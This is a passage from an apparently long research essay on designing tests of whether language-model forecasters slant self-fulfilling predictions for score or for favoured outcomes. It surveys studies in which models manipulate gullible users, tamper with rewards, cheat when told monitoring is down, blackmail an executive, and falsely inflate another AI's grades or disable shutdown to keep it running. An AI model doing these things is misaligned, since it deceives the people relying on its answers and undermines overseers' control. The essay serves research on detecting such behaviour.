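*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested whether human forecasters on Metaculus had moved towards language models' forecasts after the launch of ChatGPT, but it used too few questions to give a reliable answer. On 179 questions, after allowing for everyone's movement towards the truth, the forecasters had moved about 2.3 per cent of the way. This was not statistically significant, though the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough. The study's own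 figures imply about 1,300, because the smallest effect it could reliably detect was 6.3 per cent, or 2.7 times the estimate, and the number of questions needed grows with the square of that ratio.

### Models trained on manipulable users

The closest experiments on language models varied how many people a model could manipulate. Williams and colleagues, whose model learned to target gullible users in the therapy scenario, started with only gullible users and reduced their share in steps to 2 per cent. The targeting showed little sign of weakening as gullible users became rarer. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour from users' ratings.

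The share of gullible users determines how often the model encounters someone it can manipulate, not how much leverage it has. So although this result looks like a flat dose-response curve, it doesn't show how the model's behaviour changes with leverage. Encouraging a gullible user's harmful habit earns the same rating whether such users are common or rare, so a model that can recognise them has no incentive to treat them better when there are fewer of them.

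The result also shows how an average can hide a large shift. If a model moves its answers by 50 points for 2 per cent of readers and not at all for the rest, the average shift is one point, and a test with 196 questions would usually miss it. If the researcher expects some readers to be easier to influence, she should name them in advance and separately measure the answers the model gives them.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted three of these scenarios for eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gullible. After training, the researchers compared how harmfully each model treated gullible users and the others. Larger models exploited gullible users less in the therapy scenario (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size), but more when users asked a general chatbot whether to try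 something harmful (0.81) and in conversations about politics (0.72).

To find out why the trend reversed, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made the advice scenario more like the therapy one. Telling the model it was a therapist alone removed the link between model size and exploitation. The trend came close to the therapy result only when the prompt also described the user as vulnerable and the user's writing style no longer offered clues about them. The researchers conclude that larger models respond better to explicit reasons for caution, but are also better at detecting from someone's style that they want approval and at exploiting that desire.

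Two experimenters could therefore test the same models and find opposite trends, depending on the scenario they chose. A graded-leverage test needs several kinds of question, and the experimenter should report the trend for each kind before combining the results.

The study also weakens the claim that danger will be visible early. A model's treatment of gullible users before training did not reliably predict its treatment of them afterwards. Models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all treated the two groups of users alike at first, but after training the 4-billion-parameter model exploited gullible users more than two smaller models did. Safety training protected the larger models in the therapy scenario, since two 7-billion-parameter models without it behaved about as badly as the smallest chat models. However, all the users were simulated, and 14 billion parameters is small by current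 standards.

### From flattery to altering the reward

Another early experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), trained language models on a curriculum of increasingly serious misconduct, starting with easily found exploits such as flattery. In Eshuijs and colleagues' summary, some of this behaviour carried over to tampering with the reward itself, which the models had not been trained to do, and standard safety training did not prevent it. Williams and colleagues point out that the curriculum was carefully designed for the purpose and that the tampering was very rare. The last stage of the curriculum tested a model with tools, because a model can alter its reward only if it has access to it.

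Later work used less contrived training. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that models that learned to exploit loopholes in the company's real training tasks also behaved worse on safety tests and in realistic agentic work. Several remedies helped, including more varied safety training. Outsiders could not easily check these results because Anthropic's models and training details are not public. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) followed up at the UK AI Security Institute with *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and released their code and models.

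The best evidence on grading comes from researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) further trained two copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

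Højmark and colleagues compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The late version broke it 87 per cent of the time in the first case and 9 per cent in the second, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

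Comparing two copies serves much the same purpose as pairing. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise far less often, perhaps because they all discussed honesty. Someone who tested only the copy with the task-rewarding grader might have concluded that believing in such a grader makes a model more honest.

The researchers also checked whether the model had simply become more responsive to anyone's wishes. In 14 coding evaluations, the grader preferred a different programming style from users or developers, and other runs left the grader out. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader, while its choices between the other parties changed comparatively little. A model can therefore become more sensitive to grading without becoming equally sensitive to everything else, which is another reason to keep the scales separate.

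These results fit a gradual rise in influence-seeking, at least where grading is concerned. But capability and the amount of reinforcement learning increased together in this run, so either could have caused the rise. The experiment also varied which behaviour the grader rewarded, but not how strongly. An experimenter could vary the strength too, using documents in which honesty earns 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the marks.

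### Traders who can move the result

Human traders offer a comparison because many clearly want to profit and some can affect the outcomes they bet on. A trader's leverage depends partly on money. In simulations in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026), a large trader with a mistaken view distorted the price in proportion to their share of the market's capital.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a bet on the site Polymarket that pays a dollar if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Someone who holds the bet can buy Bitcoin just before the window closes to push the price above its starting level. After Polymarket launched the bet in February 2026, net orders on the largest Bitcoin exchange during the last ten seconds of the window rose by about 50 per cent. The price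 then partly fell back, which suggests that the orders did not reflect real news.

The traders' response depended on their leverage. In about 6 per cent of windows, the bet was still nearly even just before the close, and there the rise in orders was about 3.9 times as large as in the others. For a similar bet lasting fifteen minutes, the rise was only about 7 per cent. In August, Polymarket began to settle the five-minute bet on the average price over the last minute, so a ten-second push had only a sixth of its former effect. The signs of manipulation largely disappeared. The 921 accounts that Dai and colleagues identified as manipulators made $7.4 million from manipulated windows in the 79 days before the change, and $8,000 in an equally long period afterwards.

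The fall in profits probably exaggerates the effect of the new rule. Dai and colleagues identified manipulators by their profits, and accounts chosen for an unusually good period tend to do worse in the next one anyway. The change in orders is better evidence because it does not depend on how they chose the accounts.

These traders had money and could act in the market, so they resemble agents more than answerers. Still, their behaviour suggests how someone who understands their leverage well might seek influence. They concentrated on the windows where a push could change the result. A forecaster that behaved this way would show a small shift on average but a large one on a few questions. Researchers should therefore work out, before testing a model, how much a shift could improve the score on each question, and then check whether the largest shifts occur where there is most to gain.

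## Telling the model how much influence it has

Unlike the Bitcoin traders, who knew roughly how far a purchase would push the price, a language model asked about the roof appeal may have no estimate of how much its forecast will influence donors. It may therefore answer honestly only because it failed to work this out. A stronger model might work it out unaided. To preview how such a model would behave, a researcher can tell a current model how much influence its forecasts have and see whether they change.

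Telling the model how much influence it has replaces only one part of superhuman capability, which is knowing the effect of its own answers. The model still can't plan over long periods, for instance by forecasting accurately for a year to win the donors' trust before slanting a number. It gets no better at inventing persuasive answers, which matters little when the answer is a single number but a great deal when it is a written assessment. It also gets no better at judging when to hold back to avoid being caught, the skill that matters in the waiting version of the threshold view.

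The supplied knowledge can also be more certain than a stronger system's would be, since that system could only estimate how donors react. This matters because publishing 20 per cent was the better choice for the mayoral forecaster only if it was more than two-thirds sure how its readers would react. The researcher should also try a version that presents the knowledge as an estimate with a stated chance of being wrong.

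### A table, a simulator or documents

The simplest method is to put a table of reactions in the prompt. Suppose 60 of the hundred simulated donors will see the forecast, so the leverage is 0.6. The table then lists the real chance of success for each number the site might publish:

| Published forecast | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real chance | 36 | 48 | 60 | 72 | 84 |

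The honest answer is 60, but a forecaster maximising its score would publish 100. The leverage is high so that the gain from publishing 100 is large enough for a model to detect.

The researcher must also check that the table contains an honest answer, because a sharp threshold like the intensive care unit's can rule one out.

A table can show the model's influence exactly and takes little effort to provide. But forecasters rarely receive one in ordinary use, and a model may treat it as a hint about what to do.

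A simulator lets the model test what would happen if it published a given number. This is closer to how a capable forecaster might work, because the model has to choose which numbers to try. Those choices are also evidence of its aim. An honest forecaster might try 50, learn that the chance would be 54, then try 54 and continue towards 60. If the model found 60, went on to try 80 and 100, and then published 100, its aim would be fairly clear. However, giving the model a tool for testing the effects of different numbers is at least as strong a hint as giving it a table.

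For human donors, the simulator would have to be another model. This may be feasible, since *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper by Ashokkumar and colleagues reporting that language models can predict the results of social science experiments.

The third method is synthetic document finetuning, which Højmark and colleagues used to give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about their grader. A language model writes thousands of articles, reports and posts that take some fact for granted, and the researcher trains the tested model on them as if they were ordinary text. In this experiment, the documents would describe the appeals site and how closely donors follow its forecasts. This is the most realistic of the three methods because the question itself doesn't need to mention influence.

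Documents can suggest behaviour as well as convey facts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used documents about a fictional setting to get a model to put a chosen marker in its answers. Documents about the roof appeal should therefore describe how donors react, but never a forecaster who takes advantage of that reaction. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, suggest using a language model to screen the documents for unwanted implications about how the trained model should behave.

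### Whether implanted beliefs hold up

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared prompting with document training as ways to teach a model 24 false facts, including that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. With either method, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model used most of the facts in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. But when another model argued against the facts, the prompted model often gave them up, while the document-trained one mostly defended them. The main exceptions were facts that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity.

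The donors' reactions should be easier to implant than most of these facts. The researcher can program simulated donors to react as described, and nothing the model has already learned contradicts the description.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid a separate training run for each fact. They trained a model on documents about many false facts, with each fact in a tag before its document, so that the model would accept any new fact placed in the tag. On simple questions, an 8-billion-parameter model acted on new facts without mentioning the tag 9 per cent of the time before training and 86 per cent after training on 10,000 facts. The trained model still abandoned a fact more readily when challenged than a model trained on documents about that fact alone. A 27-billion-parameter model acted on about 90 per cent of new facts,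 but it avoided mentioning the tag while doing so at most 20 per cent of the time.

A model's influence is a fact about its own situation, and it is harder to verify that a model believes something of this kind. Sutradhar and Roger placed their larger model in a staged office scenario and stated in the tag that it was a real deployment. The model blackmailed an executive in 8 of 120 runs with the statement and 13 of 120 without it, which is no clear difference. They don't claim that models believe such statements, because a model that only goes along with one may behave the same way.

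Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, found a much larger effect. They instructed a model to pursue a hidden goal only when it was confident that nobody was watching, then gave it coding tasks with a notice that monitoring was down. After training on documents that supported the notice, the model accepted it in 84 per cent of responses, up from 48, and cheated in 58 per cent, up from 16. It never cheated in responses where it doubted the notice. Document training might help test the waiting version, but Haroen and colleagues had told this model to wait, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models do.

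A model can pass tests for an implanted belief even if the belief doesn't affect its behavior as a real one would. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied models that learn to exploit loopholes in their training tasks and then misbehave more widely. Telling a model in its training prompts that the exploits are acceptable prevents this spread. Jose and Stastny tried to implant that view before the model learned the exploits, using about 56,000 documents. The model endorsed the view, even under hostile questioning, but after it learned to exploit loopholes, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models without the documents. It also learned the exploits faster, which Jose and Stastny attribute partly to the documents' descriptions of them.

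In a further experiment, documents that linked exploits to particular ethical stances did steer later training as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that document training is better at creating new associations than at overriding old ones. How donors react to a village website would be new to a model, but any existing assumption that its answers change nothing may be harder to override. A researcher who implants a belief about the model's influence and then trains the model on its score also can't assume that the belief will shape what it learns.

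Document training also has side effects. Haroen and colleagues found that it often damaged reasoning, and Højmark and Scheurer report that one model trailed off into gibberish in 2 to 10 per cent of responses. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), such training also biases the model's internal activity towards the implanted topic, and using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduces the bias but also affects the belief. The researcher should therefore compare two copies of the model, one trained on documents in which donors follow the forecast and the other on documents in which they ignore it.

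### Four cells and a comprehension check

The experiment has two factors, whether the forecast really influences the appeal and whether the researcher tells the model about it. In two of the four cells, 60 donors see the forecast, and in the other two nobody does. If the donors are people or models, she first confirms the influence with the random forecasts that Gower-Winter and Krempl recommend.

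The donors act only after the model has answered, so the model's real influence on them can affect its answer only if it has evidence from which to infer that influence. In every cell, the researcher therefore gives the model a record of twenty past appeals under the same conditions, with a randomly chosen forecast for each and the number of donors who gave. Fitting a straight line to this record would estimate the leverage with a standard error of about 0.05. In the "told" cells she adds the table, which is always truthful, so every row shows a 60 per cent chance when the model has no influence.

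In both cells without influence, every version of the two views predicts an answer near 60. Their predictions differ when the influence is real:

| Version | Influence real, model not told | Influence real, model told |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold: reader prediction | No shift until a model can infer the reactions from the record | A shift, even in weaker models |
| Threshold: waiting | A shift only if the model infers its influence and expects to go unnoticed | A shift only if the model expects to go unnoticed |
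| Threshold: abrupt goals | No shift below the critical level | No shift below the critical level |
| Continuity: persistence | No shift | No shift |
| Continuity: gradual rise | A small shift, larger in stronger models | A larger shift than without the table |

Suppose that without influence, the model's average answer is 60 without the table and 61 with it, and that with influence, the averages are 62 and 75. Influence then shifts the answer by 2 points without the table and 14 with it, so the table adds 12 points to the effect of influence. Subtracting the averages without influence removes the one point that the model adds in response to any table. If answers in each cell have a standard deviation of ten points, the researcher needs about 125 appeals, each asked in all four cells, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an added shift of five points.

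An honest answer in the "told" cell is weak evidence of honesty if the model ignored the table. Asking the model to repeat the table isn't enough of a check, because Højmark and Scheurer found that models often recall an implanted fact when asked but don't use it in a task. The researcher can instead include some appeals that would succeed 50 per cent of the time without a forecast, but whose fixed point is still 60. A model that ignores the table will probably answer 50, an honest one that uses it will answer 60, and a score-maximising one will answer 100.

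After each forecast, she can also ask the model what the chance would be if the site published 80, and whose number the donors will see. A model may have the information that the site's forecast affects donors without connecting it to the number it is about to write. She should set each model's pass mark in advance, because dropping individual conversations after seeing the forecasts could bias the result.

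### Checking the stand-in against a stronger model

The table is a good substitute for capability only if a weaker model that has it behaves like a stronger model that inferred the same facts unaided. The researcher can check this with two existing models. Suppose the weaker model shifts by 12 points with the table and the stronger one shifts by 11 points without it. If the stronger model's answers to the comprehension questions confirm that it worked out the reactions from the record, the substitution has worked for this pair. If the stronger model had instead shifted by 2 points or by 30, the substitution would have failed, and the weaker model's answers could not be used to predict what stronger models do.

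The researcher should choose a margin in advance, such as five points, and collect enough data to rule out a larger gap between the models. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small test would probably find none even if the models differed. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of ten points and the models behave alike, about 70 appeals per model give an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a gap larger than five points.

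If the check fails, she can give the stronger model the table as well. If its answers shift further, even though it already had the information about reactions, the table itself is prompting the shift. If the table makes no difference, the gap between the models must come from something else, such as skill at finding the best-scoring number or caution about being caught.

Two models that both answer 60 in every cell also pass, but this is little evidence that the substitution works, so the researcher also needs a positive control. A table that works for two current models may not work for two models with a much larger gap in capability.

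### When the table looks like an invitation

A person given a table of donors' reactions would probably assume that somebody wanted them to use it. The table may give a model the same hint, and the shift in the model's answers would then be a response to that hint.

Presentation may matter. Sutradhar and Roger gave their larger model one of four goals, either as an instruction or as a fact in the tag. The model blackmailed the executive in 42 of 240 runs with the instruction and 23 of 240 with the fact. This evidence is weak because only one of the goals clearly raised the rate, but a table that a model reads as an instruction could have a similar extra effect.

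The researcher can address this by telling the model to publish the probability it expects to be correct once donors have read it. This makes 60 the only answer that follows the instructions, so a model that publishes 100 is not simply following them. But the instruction may also suppress a tendency that would appear in ordinary use, where people seldom spell this out, so she should run the test both with and without the instruction.

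She can also replace the table with an equally detailed but irrelevant one, perhaps about how donors to a lifeboat appeal react to another website. If the forecasts rise just as much, knowledge of the model's own influence isn't the cause. Haroen and colleagues ran a similar control and found that notices unrelated to the training documents had little effect. In other runs, she can place the relevant table among several irrelevant ones so it stands out less.

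A capable model may still identify which table matters and infer why it is there. Document training avoids this hint because the prompt contains no table. If the model shifts about as far after document training as it does with the table, the hint is unlikely to explain the shift, provided the documents never describe a forecaster exploiting its influence.

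## Testing whether answers shift with their consequences

Telling a model about its influence can reveal whether it will slant a forecast to get a better score. A model might also slant an answer because it favours the outcome the answer would lead to, even when doing so wouldn't improve its score. A consequence preference is a stable tendency to favour answers that lead to one outcome over another. A consequence test looks for such a preference by changing only what the answers lead to.

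### A bank run that accuracy cannot decide

Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast before they decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a chance of p, the real chance is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so these forecasts are fixed points. The table gives the real chance and the expected quadratic score for five forecasts.

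| Published forecast | Real chance of a run | Expected score | Who might publish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.84 | A forecaster that cares only about preventing runs |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 | An honest forecaster |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 | An honest forecaster |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 | An honest forecaster |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 | A forecaster that maximises its score |

Correctness alone gives a model no reason to answer 10 per cent rather than 90, because both come true and both score 0.82. An honest model with a preference against bank runs would answer 10 per cent. A model that maximises its score would answer 100 per cent, since f(1) = 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946, which gives a score of 2 × 0.946 − 1 = 0.892.

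A preference for 10 may be benign. Oesterheld and colleagues write that a forecaster would ideally not think about influencing the world at all, but that if it does, it should choose good fixed points over bad ones. This is still a preference about consequences, though, and nobody asked the model to prevent bank runs. A model that preferred a less welcome outcome, such as the success of a rival bank, could answer 90 and be just as accurate.

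A model that answers 10 per cent every time may also have no preference about bank runs. Runs are rare, so it may start from a low guess. If it then corrects that guess step by step, as in repeated retraining, it ends at 10 from any start below 60 per cent and at 90 from any start above 60. The researcher can't tell from this question alone why the model chose 10.

### A comparison arm with nothing to choose

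One useful comparison is a version of the question in which a rule settles the answer. Heitzig (2026) proposes such a rule in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*. He worries that a capable system could learn to exploit the choice among several self-fulfilling answers, so he has the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of one number. He doesn't object to forecasts having influence, since people consult a forecaster to act on what it tells them.

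Readers who receive a set of probabilities may settle on any part of it and act on that part. Heitzig requires the set to contain exactly the probabilities that all these readings would produce. If the set only had to contain the probability it brings about, the oracle would still have to choose, because the set containing only 10 per cent and the set containing only 90 per cent would both qualify. Heitzig counts an empty answer as one of the readings, so every acceptable set includes the probability of a run when the oracle says nothing. He proves that there is always a smallest acceptable set, which the oracle has to report.

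If the answer has to be an interval, the smallest one is easy to find under two conditions. Raising the forecast must never lower the real chance, and readers who see an interval must not react more extremely than they would to some single number within it. Suppose the chance of a run is 30 per cent without a forecast. Publishing 30 would make it 24.6, publishing 24.6 would make it about 19.5, and the numbers continue down towards 10. The oracle reports "10 to 30 per cent". If the chance without a forecast were 70, the numbers would rise and it would report "70 to 90 per cent". (The bank-run function breaks the first condition slightly for forecasts below 1 per cent, but this doesn't affect either interval.)

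The researcher can ask the same model for a single number in one arm and for this interval in the other. In the single-number arm, the model loses no accuracy by choosing 10 over 90. In the interval arm, only one answer is correct, so a model that shifts the interval towards a favoured outcome makes a measurable mistake. If the single numbers shift with the consequences and the intervals stay correct, the model uses its preference only to break ties. If the intervals shift too, the preference is strong enough to reduce accuracy.

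However, a model that must estimate the starting chance itself regains some choice over its answer. A start of 59 per cent gives "10 to 59" and a start of 61 gives "61 to 90", so shading the estimate by two points could reverse the message. The researcher should therefore supply the starting chance and the table of reactions. Heitzig also offers a variant that includes every fixed point. For any start between 10 and 90, it gives "10 to 90 per cent", which is even-handed but gives depositors very little information.

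The rule can also produce awkward answers when readers dislike uncertainty. In one of Heitzig's examples, a wide range unsettles the founder of a start-up. If the set need not be an interval, the smallest one is a band from 10 to about 26 per cent plus a few isolated numbers above it. His results are mathematical, and he does not test them on a model.

The outer code in Bengio and colleagues' design may pick the fixed point with the lower predicted harm. This is also a preference about consequences, though an explicit one. Heitzig offers his rule as an alternative that doesn't favour any outcome.

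### Judges told what their verdicts would cause

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta and colleagues ran something close to a consequence test and found that AI judges tended to become more lenient when told that their verdicts mattered. They collected 1,520 answers from three sets of test prompts and froze them before judging. The answers included safe responses, subtly harmful or flawed ones, openly harmful ones and refusals. Three models, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, then labelled every answer safe or unsafe under four different system prompts, giving 18,240 judgements.

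The baseline prompt told the judge only that it was a helpful assistant. The other prompts added that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently removed from use, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users. Gupta and colleagues describe this as one added sentence, but the prompts add two, under the heading "IMPORTANT CONTEXT". The first tells the judge that it is taking part in safety monitoring, a critical safety audit or a deployment decision, depending on the prompt.

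The largest shift in the main analysis was −9.8 percentage points. The DeepSeek-R1 judge labelled 33.1 per cent of the subtly harmful answers unsafe under the baseline prompt and 23.3 per cent when high scores promised deployment. The paper reports that judges did not become stricter in 58 of 72 comparisons. Its full tables show 56, and in ten of those nothing changed, so the judges became more lenient in 46 comparisons and stricter in 16. The same tables give these counts for each prompt:

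| What the judge was told | More lenient | No change | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores lead to retraining | 19 | 3 | 2 |
| Low scores lead to permanent removal | 15 | 3 | 6 |
| High scores lead to wide deployment | 12 | 4 | 8 |

Gupta and colleagues expected the promise of deployment to make judges stricter, because an unsafe model would then reach millions of people. Instead, like the other two prompts, it tended to make them more lenient, which is evidence against the idea that they were pursuing a goal such as protecting the public. The judges could still have been siding with the model under review, since that would make them lenient under all three prompts. But then they should have been most lenient when the model faced permanent removal, and leniency was more common when it faced only retraining. The researchers suggested a general habit of avoiding conflict, which fits these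 results better than either goal.

Other studies also find that stakes alone can change a model's answers. In *ContextAdapt*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) gave 12 models low-stakes and high-stakes versions of professional dilemmas, with both versions governed by the same professional rule. The rate at which the models recommended the appropriate action still differed between versions by an average of 10.3 points. Naming the profession, or making the model an adviser instead of the decision-maker, had little effect.

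Most of the leniency came from one of the two sets of safety prompts. On the other set, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 became stricter more often than they became more lenient. A third set, made up of ordinary questions, was not included in the 72 comparisons. On that set, the share of flawed answers that DeepSeek-V3 labelled unsafe fell by 12.5 percentage points when the prompt said high scores would lead to deployment, but the share of refusals it labelled unsafe rose by up to 11 points when the prompt mentioned consequences.

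Two features of the design make even the average shift hard to interpret. No prompt added neutral text of the same length and urgency, so the judges may have been responding to the tone. Each judge also labelled each answer only once per prompt. The DeepSeek-R1 judge samples its words at random, so it might have changed some labels even if it had been given the baseline prompt twice.

This judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched the reasoning for keywords such as "retrain", "shut down", "production" and "consequence", and reported no match in 4,560 judgements. They conclude that the stakes affected the verdicts without appearing in the reasoning. But a keyword search would miss a remark such as "this model might be taken offline". A count of exactly zero also suggests that the search may not have worked, because "production" and "consequence"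 are ordinary words in a discussion of dangerous chemicals. The researchers could have checked by planting reasoning that mentioned the stakes. Their result tables also account for only 3,460 of the 4,560 judgements.

### Graders that decide another model's fate

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (ICML 2026), Potter and colleagues tested whether eight leading models would protect another AI system from being shut down. In most scenarios, the model had tools that let it, for example, change a settings file. In the condition closest to an answerer's situation, the model only wrote an assessment, which determined whether the other system would be shut down.

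*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, describes the two scenarios in this arm. In one, the model summarises a year of financial data and gives the other system a grade from A to C. The data show steady losses, so an honest grade is C, which triggers a shutdown. In the other, the model marks 20 pieces of the system's work, which the researchers chose so that it would fail. The model learns from company files or a stored memory how well the two have worked together, including a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, but nobody asks it to protect the system.

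Models sometimes inflated another system's marks, and did so more if that system had been cooperative. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, reasoning that this would lift the other system above the threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused tasks that would lead to a shutdown and argued that the other system deserved an appeal. An experimenter should count open refusals separately from inflated marks because, although a refusal may also delay a shutdown, it doesn't mislead the person reading the assessment.

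The study's headline rate of up to 99 per cent is the maximum across all conditions, not the rate of score inflation. The highest rates Kahn reports, 99.7 and 97 per cent, are for disabling a shutdown mechanism and copying another model's files. For inflated assessments, the researchers calculate a difference from a baseline, not the share of reports that were false.

The replication ran each condition 50 times and found an effect in the same direction in most scenarios, but could not confirm its size. Across the behaviours it tested, its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. With 50 runs, chance alone can move a rate near 50 per cent by about 14 points. But the original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with an unchanged setup, perhaps because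 Google had altered the model.

The replicators also replaced the AI system with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. They found no significant difference in how much the four models they tested protected the human and the AI. This counts against a special loyalty among AI systems. The models may be generous to any colleague with a good record, or reluctant to cause harm.

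Axios quotes Yujin Potter, one of the original researchers, as saying "we are describing the outcome, not claiming an intrinsic motive", and Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) makes the same point. Kahn lists the explanations the study leaves open, including role-playing, imitation of the training data, too broad a notion of harm, and a real wish to preserve other models.

A real preference should also be stable, but related behaviour varies greatly with the setting. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang had models make shutdown decisions about themselves. When the setting mentioned another AI system, GPT-4o's rate of protecting itself rose from 1 to 43 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 2 to 83 per cent.

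If today's models favour the survival of other AI systems, that counts against the persistence claim and against any abrupt version that places the critical level above those models. The evidence for a gradual rise is also weak. The replicators tested five Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 397 billion parameters and found that protective behaviour of all kinds mostly became less common as size increased, though not steadily. They suggest that larger models may have absorbed their safety training better or may be more aware that they are being tested.

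### Optimism about everything

A forecaster may also be optimistic whether or not anyone reads its forecasts. It might publish 10 per cent for the bank run because it underestimates the probability of bad events, rather than to prevent one.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for such optimism in 16 models. For each of 60 scenarios, such as a person sitting an exam, they asked separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure, then added the two estimates and subtracted 100. They call a positive result optimism and a negative one pessimism. Fourteen models scored from 4.2 to 16.6 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −5.1 and −7.7.

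This measure can't show which outcome a model favours, because swapping the two estimates does not change their sum. A model scores +10 whether it gives success 70 per cent and failure 40 per cent or the reverse. A positive score shows that the model's estimates add up to more than 100 per cent, perhaps because it overestimates whatever it is asked about. The difference between the two estimates would be more informative about optimism, but interpreting it requires knowing how likely success is.

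Two of the findings still help in designing a consequence test. When a scenario stated the probability, all the models repeated it and the distortion disappeared, so the researcher should supply the relevant probabilities. The distortion also depended on the training a model received after its initial training on text. This later training lowered the result by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen models that Cho and Koshiyama compared with their untuned versions, and raised it by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama models. This is another reason to compare each model with itself under different consequences before comparing it with another model.

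### Reversing which answer leads to which consequence

A test for consequence preferences must include a version that reverses which answer leads to which consequence. *Context Over Content* lacks one, since leniency never hurts the model under review. A reversed prompt could tell the judge that high-scoring models will be retired because the programme no longer needs them. A judge that protects the other model would then become stricter, while one that relaxes at any mention of stakes would stay lenient. Reversed peer-preservation scenarios could have the company shut down every system that passes and the researcher supply good work instead of bad. A protective grader would mark the good work down, but a merely generous one would not.

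For forecasts, the simplest reversal changes the event's consequences. Suppose residents are voting on whether to build a bus depot at the north or south end of town, and a newspaper publishes the chance that the north site wins. Voters like to back a winner, so the published chance affects the real one, following the same curve as in the bank run. In the first version, building on the north site would close a clinic, and in the second, building on the south site would. An honest model that aims to keep the clinic open would give 10 per cent in the first version and 90 in the second. A model that is merely biased towards low numbers would give 10 in both, and a score-maximising model would give 100 in both.

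This reversal does not rule out optimism, because a model biased towards good outcomes would also predict that the clinic survives in both versions. The curve could magnify a small bias. If optimism moved the model's first guess from 58 to 62 per cent and the model then searched for a fixed point, its answer would move from 10 to 90 per cent.

A better test keeps the event the same and reverses how the forecast affects it. Suppose a health service publishes the chance that a town will run out of flu vaccine. In one version, clinics respond to a high forecast by ordering more, which makes a shortage less likely. In the other, patients respond by hoarding appointments, which makes one more likely. The researcher sets the fixed point at 50 per cent and the leverage at −0.4 in the first version and 0.4 in the second. Honesty and the quadratic score then both favour 50 in each version, and the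 other tendencies separate:

| Tendency | Clinics order more | Patients hoard |
|---|---|---|
| Honest or score-maximising | 50% | 50% |
| Wants to prevent a shortage | Above 50% | Below 50% |
| Optimistic | Below 50% | Below 50% |
| Pessimistic | Above 50% | Above 50% |

Suppose a model's average forecast of a shortage is 58 per cent when clinics order more and 46 per cent when patients hoard. Half the difference, six points, is its response to the consequences. The two forecasts average 52 per cent, two points above the correct 50, so the model also overestimates shortages by two points regardless of the consequences. A researcher who ran only the first version would have attributed the full eight-point overestimate to a preference.

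Acting on a preference reduces accuracy here, unlike in the bank run, where a model can choose between 10 and 90 without losing accuracy. In the version with clinics, raising the forecast from 50 to 70 per cent lowers the real chance of a shortage to 42 per cent, but raises the average squared penalty from 0.25 to about 0.32. A model with a weak preference might therefore answer 50 in both versions and still use its preference to break a tie. The researcher should also run the bus-depot test and compare the results.

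She also needs to try several kinds of outcome, because a model whose answers don't shift when vaccine shortages are at stake may still shift them for something else. The model's stated preferences could suggest outcomes to test. Others might be the sales of the company that built it, or whether another AI system stays in use.

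## Measuring stated preferences and their link to answers

Researchers usually measure a model's stated preferences by asking it which of two outcomes it would prefer, for thousands of pairs. They then look for a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that the preferred outcome in each pair has the higher one.

### Turning choices into utilities

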